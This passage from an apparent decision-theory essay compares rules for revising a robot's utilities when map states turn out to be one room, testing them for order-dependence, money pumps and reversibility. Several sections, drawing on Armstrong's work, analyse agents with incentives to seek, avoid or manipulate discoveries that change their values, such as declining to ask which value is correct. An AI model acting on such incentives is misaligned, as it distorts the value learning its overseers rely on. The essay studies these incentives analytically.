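This can reverse preferences that didn't have to change. Suppose a robot's old map lists a workshop worth 10, a cellar worth 0, and the same canteen twice, worth 9 each time. When the robot discovers the duplicate, it could keep all its preferences, because the two entries have the same value. But ResolveShift draws an arrow of 1 + 1 = 2 from the workshop to the canteen, an arrow of 10 from the workshop to the cellar, and an arrow of 9 + 9 = 18 from the canteen to the cellar. HodgeRank then values the workshop at 12/3 = 4 and the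 canteen at 16/3 = 5.33. The canteen comes first, even though the workshop ranked higher in every old comparison between the two. If the building had no cellar, the workshop would come first.

Partial coefficients cause a similar problem. Suppose three old places are worth 10, 6 and 2, and each corresponds to a single new place, the second and third fully but the best only to degree 0.2. The arrows between the best place and the other two shrink from 4 and 8 to 0.8 and 1.6, while the arrow between the second and third stays at 4. HodgeRank then gives the three places 0.8, 1.07 and −1.87, so the best place falls to second. An agent might reasonably care less about something it was confused about, but this method would also raise a confused concept towards the middle if the agent had ranked it last.

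The obvious remedy is to average the arrows instead of adding them. Jiang and colleagues do this with viewers' ratings, so that a film doesn't gain just because more people compared it. The robot's net arrows become 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3. These are consistent, since 0.2 + 0.3 = 0.5. The ratio goes back to 1.5, and the workshop returns to first place.

But this also removes the reason to use comparisons. The average difference between the members of two groups always equals the difference between the groups' averages, so averaging the arrows after a merge always reproduces the equal average (or, with partial coefficients, an average weighted by those coefficients). For a merge, ResolveShift with HodgeRank therefore either reproduces equal averaging in more steps or distorts it. The fit is more useful when comparisons are missing, or when the agent's old preferences were already inconsistent and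 there were no old values to average.

HodgeRank also measures how much of the conflict its values fail to explain. Jiang and colleagues call this a "certificate of reliability" because large leftover errors mean the data may not support any sensible ranking. This measure can be badly misleading after a merge. When the robot averages its arrows, the leftover error is 0, which suggests perfect reliability, even though the comparisons between AB and E conflict, with a weight of 4.8 in one direction and 5.2 in the other. If the robot adds its arrows and keeps the opposing ones separate, the fit leaves about 99% of their total squared weight unexplained. The second figure reflects much better how little the robot can learn about the new rooms from the old preferences.

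### Running time, ties and missing maps

ResolveShift moves the arrows quickly, using at most about n²m² additions for n old states and m new ones. HodgeRank then takes a number of steps proportional to m³, and its values are unique except for the choice of zero point.

EGEDmin is much slower in general. niplav proves that finding even one of its answers is NP-hard by showing that a fast method would solve Slater's problem, the known hard problem of finding the order closest to the results of a tournament. A robot that has only merged states can avoid the search because it can read off the one-way arrows.

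niplav also proves that EGEDmin's answer needn't be unique. In the extreme case of a graph with no arrows, every order takes the same number of edits. Ties are common in less extreme cases too. Across all 33,554,432 possible graphs with five nodes, EGEDmin returns 9.43 orders on average, and niplav conjectures that the average grows without limit as graphs get larger.

Neither method always preserves the parts of a ranking that were already consistent. Someone might have consistent preferences among fruits and among dairy products, but not among all foods, and would presumably want a repair to keep the consistent parts. The essay proves that no fast method can guarantee this, even if it can return several orders and each consistent part only has to be preserved in one of them. The proof stacks k separate three-option cycles. Picking one preference from each cycle gives a consistent part,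 and there are 3ᵏ ways to do this. A single order can agree with at most 2ᵏ of them, so the method would have to return at least 1.5ᵏ orders.

A weaker requirement is that a set of options should stay on top if every option in it beats every option outside it. niplav proves that EGEDmin meets this requirement. The essay conjectures that HodgeRank does too when all arrows have equal weight, and a computer check confirmed this for every graph with up to five nodes. The conjecture can't extend to the weights that ResolveShift produces, because the workshop beat everything else in the building and still lost first place.

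HodgeRank can give different results depending on whether the agent repairs its preferences after every update or only after the last one, as niplav proves.

Unlike de Blanc's method, ResolveShift can't compute the map between the two models, so the agent has to supply it, including its coefficients. But ResolveShift's nodes can be anything the agent has preferences about, including whole histories like the two that Ines ranked apart.

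Arrows between states can't represent every kind of inconsistent preference. An agent's preference between gambles on A and B might reverse when the odds change from 25% and 75% to 30% and 70%. An arrow from A to B would represent the first preference and an arrow from B to A the second, but drawing both wouldn't record which gambles the agent preferred. niplav found no satisfactory way to represent and repair such preferences.

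## Testing the chosen rule

Testing a rule on one merge at a time misses some of its faults. The robot may find more merges later, or it may expect a discovery before making it. Someone else may know about the merge first, or the discovery may turn out to be wrong. The robot can check how its rule works in each of these cases before relying on it.

### Repeated merges

Suppose three entries on a map are worth 9, 3 and 0, and all three turn out to be one room. The robot might learn this all at once or in two steps. If it uses the equal average, the order matters:

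| Merged first | Value after the first step | Final value |
|---|---|---|
| All three | – | 4 |
| 9 and 3 | 6 | 3 |
| 9 and 0 | 4.5 | 3.75 |
| 3 and 0 | 1.5 | 5.25 |

The final map is the same in every row, but a place worth 4.5 would rank above the room in the first three rows and below it in the last. In a two-step merge, the entry that joins last gets half the weight. The robot can fix this by storing a count with each value. The 6 then counts as two entries, and the last merge gives (2 × 6 + 0) / 3 = 4.

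A rule that always compromises needs extra information like this to keep the result from depending on the order in which states merge. Suppose a rule uses only the two current values, leaves equal values unchanged, and puts the result strictly between two values that differ. Three states have values 10, 10 and 0. If the two 10s merge first, they stay at 10, and merging that with the 0 gives some value v below 10. If a 10 and the 0 merge first, they give v, and merging that with the other 10 gives a value above v.

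The maximum and the minimum each select an existing value instead of averaging, and they give 9 and 0 in any order of merging. Credence weighting does average, but each merged room can keep its total credence for later merges, which serves the same purpose as the count. With credences of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 in the entries 9, 3 and 0, a single merge gives 0.2 × 9 + 0.3 × 3 = 2.7. If the 9 and the 3 merge first, the merged room has a value of 2.7 / 0.5 = 5.4 and a credence of 0.5, and merging it with the 0 gives 0.5 × 5.4 = 2.7 again.

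HodgeRank, which fits values to pairwise comparisons, can fail. In niplav's counterexample, an agent prefers a to b by 1 and then changes its world model twice:

- In the first change, a turns out to be d to degree 0.28, while b turns out to be c to degree 0.57 and e to degree 0.43.
- In the second change, d turns out to be nothing at all, c turns out to be f to degree 0.014, and e turns out to be f to degree 0.34 and g to degree 0.66.

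After the first change, one arrow runs from d to c with a weight of 0.28 × 0.57 = 0.1596, and another runs from d to e with a weight of 0.1204. If the agent waits until the end to repair its preferences, both arrows disappear with d, and f and g tie. If it repairs them straight away, c is 0.1596 below d and e is 0.1204 below d, so e is 0.0392 above c. This difference remains after d is removed, and it leads the agent to prefer g over f by 0.66 × 0.014 × 0.0392, or about 0.0004. niplav conjectures that some other repair method would give the same result whether the agent repairs its preferences straight away or at the end.

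The counterexample needs a state that disappears and a pair of states with no arrow between them. Neither happens when states only merge, and HodgeRank then passes if the agent adds up the arrows and subtracts opposing ones. Each option's fitted value is its net total divided by the number of options, n, and the fitted values add up to 0. If an option's fitted value is r, subtracting each fitted value from r and adding the results gives n × r, which is the option's original net total. So a repair leaves every net total unchanged. A merged state's net total is the sum of its members' net totals, because the arrows between members cancel, so the timing of the repairs doesn't affect the result. For example, a fourth place worth 5 ends up 3 above the merged room, whatever the order of merges and repairs.

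The other versions of HodgeRank fail because their results depend on the order of merging. Averaging the arrows gives the same results as the equal average, so it has the same problem. The pseudocode in *Resolving von Neumann-Morgenstern Inconsistent Preferences* keeps opposing arrows separate. This puts the fourth place 1.5 above the room if everything merges at once, but 2.6 above it if the 9 and the 3 merge first.

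### Incentives to seek or avoid the discovery

Suppose the robot has a credence of 0.1 in A and 0.4 in B. Together, the two places contribute 0.1 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 1 to its expected utility. After the merge, it has a credence of 0.5 in AB:

| Rule | Value of AB | Contribution | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 10 | 5 | +4 |
| Equal average | 5 | 2.5 | +1.5 |
| Credence weighting | 2 | 1 | 0 |
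| Minimum | 0 | 0 | −1 |

The changes don't depend on where the scale's zero is, because adding 100 to every value would add 50 to the contribution both before and after.

Suppose the robot thinks its parcel test has an even chance of confirming the merge, and it judges the future by the values it will have then. If it uses the maximum, the test is worth 2 to it, even if the result won't affect where it goes. It would also prefer a sloppy test that was more likely to report a merge. If it uses the minimum, it would give up as much as 0.5 in value to avoid finding out.

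Credence weighting removes this incentive. If P(t) is the total credence in the group that became t, the rule's definition means that the new room contributes exactly what its old entries did:

P(t) × U'(t) = sum over s in the group of P(s) × U(s).

Every old state belongs to exactly one group, so adding up these equations over all the new rooms gives the new expected utility on the left and the old one on the right. This is the *law of total expectation*, by which an overall average equals the average of the group averages, weighted by the groups' probabilities. No other rule keeps every group's contribution the same. For AB, the only solution to 0.5v = 1 is v = 2.

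The rule must use the credences the robot holds when it makes the discovery, which can conflict with the previous test. Suppose the robot has merged the 9 and the 3 into a room worth 5.4, and then becomes 90% sure that it is in that room rather than the place worth 0. The two states now contribute 0.9 × 5.4 = 4.86 to its expected utility. If they merge, the new state must be worth 4.86 to keep expected utility the same, but 2.7 to match the result of a single merge at the start.

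*Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (Armstrong, 2015) studies the same kind of incentive in agents that learn their values from people. In one example, an agent can bake one cake or cause three deaths, and thinks it equally likely that it should value cakes or deaths. If it doesn't ask which, it causes three deaths, with an expected utility of 0.5 × 3 = 1.5. If it already expects the answer to be "cake", asking leads to one cake and a utility of 1, so it doesn't ask.

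Armstrong proposes that an agent shouldn't be able to change the expected correctness of any value by its choice of action, and calls this *conservation of expected ethics*. A commenter on Armstrong's later post *Conservation of expected ethics isn't enough* points out that the philosopher Frank Arntzenius had already described roughly the same condition under the name Weak Desire Reflection.

The condition isn't sufficient. Suppose the agent can make either three of one thing or one of the other, and will find out which thing is easier to make before it acts. Its expected utility is 1.5, because it will make three of the easy one. If it learns that the right value is "the hard one", its expected utility falls to 1. It therefore avoids learning this, even though its credence in each value would stay at 0.5. Armstrong's full condition requires conservation for every action and given any fact.

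No rule can conserve the robot's values for every action, because going to A and going to B now lead to the same room. Credence weighting is neutral only for a robot that will end up at A and B in the proportions that set the weights. If the robot can choose to drive to A, its best option before the merges is worth 10. After both merges, with AB at 2, its best option is CD at 5.5, so it has a reason not to look for the parcel. Taking the maximum would be neutral for this robot, because its best option would stay at 10.

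A robot can also remove the incentive without changing its rule. When an agent switches from a utility function u to another, v, Armstrong has it adopt

v − E(v | it switches) + E(u | it doesn't switch),

where E is the expected value. The last two terms are constants, so they don't affect any later choice. If only A and B merge and the robot uses the maximum, it subtracts 4 from every new value. AB, C, E and D are then worth 6, 2, 1.2 and 1, in the same order as before, and its total expected utility stays the same.

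*Learning values versus indifference* points out that this leaves the agent with no incentive to manipulate the update, but no incentive to preserve it either. If a cleaner came to remove the parcel before the robot could finish the test, the robot wouldn't stop them. Armstrong adds that the agent would give up anything it was going to value later for a tiny gain in what it values now.

The robot has these incentives only if it anticipates the discovery. In *Unintended Consequences*, Halpern, Piermont and Vierø (2026) model an agent that can observe evidence to which it had assigned zero probability. Their model specifies what the agent will believe afterwards, but the agent doesn't have to anticipate its own reaction. A robot that had never considered that A and B might be one room would have no reason to seek or avoid the parcel test.

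### Trading across the update

A *money pump* is a series of trades that an agent accepts one by one, ending up with what it started with but less money. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a stamp collector who prefers stamp A to B, B to C, and C to A. A dealer can charge her 10 cents each time to swap A for C, C for B, and B for A, and then start again. The example assumes that she can weigh stamps against money, and that each swap stays worth some payment to her however much she has already paid.

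Suppose the robot can pay in battery charge, with one unit worth 1 on its utility scale. A trader already knows that A and B are one room. Let v be the value the robot will give AB. If v is above 5.2, the value of E, the trader starts with the robot at B:

1. Before the discovery, the trader charges up to 5.2 to move the robot from B to E.
2. After it, the trader charges up to v − 5.2 to move the robot from E to AB.

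The robot is back in the same room and has paid up to v. If v is below 5.2, the trader starts with the robot at E:

1. Before the discovery, the trader charges up to 4.8 to move the robot from E to A.
2. After it, the trader charges up to 5.2 − v to move the robot from AB back to E.

The robot loses up to 10 − v this way. E's value cancels out of both totals, so each total is just the distance from v to one of the two old values. The trader can take almost 10 if the robot uses the maximum or the minimum, almost 5 if it uses the equal average, and almost 8 if it uses credence weighting and values AB at 2.

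If the robot valued AB at exactly 5.2, it wouldn't pay to move between AB and E, but the trader could use C instead. If CD gets 5.5, the robot would pay up to 4 to go from C to A before the discovery and up to 0.3 to go from AB to CD after it. To block every such trade, the robot would have to tie AB with every place that used to rank between A and B, as it did when it refused to reverse any old preference. If it accepts that some of these trades remain possible, the midpoint limits the damage, because v is then at most 5 from either old value.

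The best reply is that the trader exploits the robot's ignorance rather than any incoherence. The stamp collector holds conflicting preferences at the same time. The robot preferred E to B when it thought B was a separate place, and may prefer AB to E now that it knows better, but it never held both preferences at once. Someone who knows that a painting is a forgery can similarly profit from a sensible buyer who doesn't. Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* requires, in its definition of a money pump, that the agent know in advance what decision problem it faces. If the robot had known about the merge, it would have given the room a single value from the start.

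A robot that only suspects the merge can take that possibility into account. Suppose it uses the maximum and has a credence of 0.3 that A and B are one room. Being at B is then worth 0.3 × 10 = 3, so it will pay at most 2.2 to move to E. This is a reasonable gamble. If the merge is real, the robot might pay another 4.8 to go back and lose 7 in total, but if the merge isn't real, it has paid 2.2 for an improvement of 5.2. If its credence in the merge is above 0.52, it prefers B to E and refuses the first trade.

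The reply doesn't protect a robot that ignores what it suspects. Suppose the robot has a pass for a lift that goes to A with probability 0.2 and to B otherwise. It sells the pass to a trader for 2, though it knows that the parcel test might confirm the merge and that the maximum would then make the pass worth 10. The trader, who knows no more than the robot, can sell the pass back for 10 after a merge and for 2 otherwise, so the trader never loses and sometimes gains 8. With credence weighting at the same odds, the pass is worth 2 either way and the trader gains nothing.

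*Three Variations on Money Pump, Common Prior, and Trade* (2024) proves a similar result for credences. A probability distribution is either *disintegrable*, roughly meaning that it is an average of the agent's possible later credences, or open to a money pump, but never both. The robot can protect itself under the maximum by pricing the pass at 0.7 × 2 + 0.3 × 10 = 4.4, but it then has the incentive to find merges again.

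According to Pettigrew, in *How should your beliefs change when your awareness grows?*, an agent such as the robot can't consciously plan for a possibility it hasn't thought of, because thinking of it is already the change it was meant to plan for. We can still check whether the agent's response fits some plan that would have been reasonable. The betting argument requires only that the agent's present credences be an average of the ones it might adopt. For example, someone with a credence of 1/2 that a friend is on the political left may plan to lower it to 5/12 after one new distinction occurs to them and raise it to 7/12 after another. If awareness could grow in more than one way, some other response can always balance the actual one, so the argument doesn't rule out any response. The robot could therefore defend any value for AB by supposing that a different discovery would have moved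 the value in the other direction.

The robot could also avoid the trap by never revising its plans. *Open-minded updatelessness* uses the term *closed-mindedly updateless* for agents that ignore new possibilities and stay committed to their current plan. These agents are consistent over time, but the post considers closed-mindedness clearly undesirable if their original beliefs left out something important. A closed-minded robot would keep ranking A above B, and would pay up to 10 for a drive from one door of the room to the other.

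### Trading with a robot that suspends judgement

A robot that leaves AB unranked against E has no preference between them for the trader to exploit after the discovery. Whether the robot is safe depends on what it does when neither option is better. niplav mentions that an agent could take a default option or choose at random.

If the robot stays where it is by default, the trader can move it from B to E before the discovery, but can't charge it to go back. If the robot chooses at random and the trader charges 1 for each move between AB and E, the robot accepts half of the offers and loses an average of 0.5 per offer. The trader can repeat this forever without another discovery, whereas a robot with a single value for AB can lose only once per merge.

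The robot can avoid this problem by remembering the options it has turned down and refusing anything worse than one of them. It may spend 1 unit of charge to go from E to AB, because AB minus 1 isn't clearly worse than E. It then won't spend another unit to return, because it would be at E with 2 units less charge than if it had stayed. The same policy works when the robot's choices span the discovery. If it has spent 5 units to move from B to E, it won't spend more to return to a room it could have stayed in. It has lost those 5 units, but E minus 5 is worth 0.2, which isn't clearly worse than a room that might be worth anything from 0 to 10.

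Gustafsson's *Money Pumps, Incompleteness, and Indeterminacy* distinguishes preferences with real gaps from merely indeterminate ones, and argues that the usual money-pump argument for transitivity fails if gaps are allowed. So it matters what the robot means by leaving AB unranked. Treating AB's value as a single unknown number makes sense only if the robot thinks AB has a value that isn't settled yet. If it thinks AB has no such value, only its memory can prevent a series of permitted trades from making it worse off.

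### Withdrawing the update

Suppose the robot learns that the parcel it found at B was a second one, left by a cleaner. A and B are separate rooms after all, and the robot needs its old values back.

The robot can't recover the old values of A and B from the value of AB. If AB is worth 5, A and B might have been worth 10 and 0, or 7 and 3, or 5 each. Any rule that leaves equal values unchanged has this problem. If it turns 10 and 0 into v, it also turns v and v into v, so the robot can't work out from v which pair it started with. HodgeRank with added arrows can change equal values, but it depends only on the sum of a group's old values, so it gives the same result for 10 and 0 as for 5 and 5.

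The robot therefore has to store its five old utilities and the merge map, which records which room each entry became. Without them, it would have to treat the correction as an ordinary split, and A and B would each inherit 5. A, which used to be the best place in the building, would then rank below E.

A robot that isn't certain of the merge always needs the old values. If its credence in the merge is 0.6 and it would value a merged room at 5, going to the door marked A is worth 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 10 = 7, and going to the door marked B is worth 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 0 = 3. A therefore stays above E and E above B, and A doesn't lose its place above E until the credence passes 0.96. Armstrong's compensation also needs the old utilities, because it includes the expected value of u if the switch doesn't happen.

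Storing the old values is enough only if nothing has changed since the merge. Suppose the owner installs a useful shelf while the robot believes in the merge, and the robot raises AB's value from 5 to 7. Adding 2 to both old values would make A 12 and B 2, but if the shelf is in the room behind door A, only A should gain. So the robot also has to record why it changed AB's value and where the reason applies.

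The way the robot handles evidence can also make the merge irreversible. In the model of Halpern and colleagues, the agent treats an observation as fact, rules out every causal model that couldn't have produced it, and uses only the remaining models in later updates. A robot that recorded "my parcel is at B" in this way could never return to its old map, even if it had kept all its old values. It would do better to record "I saw a parcel at B that looked like mine", which is possible under both maps.

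### The rules against the tests

The table uses a credence of 0.1 in A and 0.4 in B. E is the trader's stopover. HodgeRank adds the arrows and subtracts opposing ones. Shifting its values to keep E at 5.2 puts AB at 4.47. The last column gives the values that A and B would inherit if the robot withdrew the merge without having stored their old values.

| Rule | Repeated merges | Change in expected utility | Limit on the trader's gain | A and B after withdrawal |
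|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal average | Fails unless it stores counts | +1.5 | 5 | 5 each |
| Credence weighting | Passes if it carries the original weights forward | 0 | 8 | 2 each |
| Maximum | Passes | +4 | 10 | 10 each |
| Minimum | Passes | −1 | 10 | 0 each |
| Midpoint | Fails unless it stores the best and worst values | +1.5 | 5 | 5 each |
| Suspending judgement | Passes if it stores the best and worst values | Anything from −1 to +4 | No round trip if it remembers what it turned down | Unknown, from 0 to 10 |
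| HodgeRank | Passes for merges alone | +1.23 | 5.53 | 4.47 each |

The table has no row for stripping because the results depend on which part of the old utilities the robot removes, and the obvious choices reproduce the first four rules. It also leaves out rescaling, duplicate entries and the axioms for ranking sets, which favour different rules.
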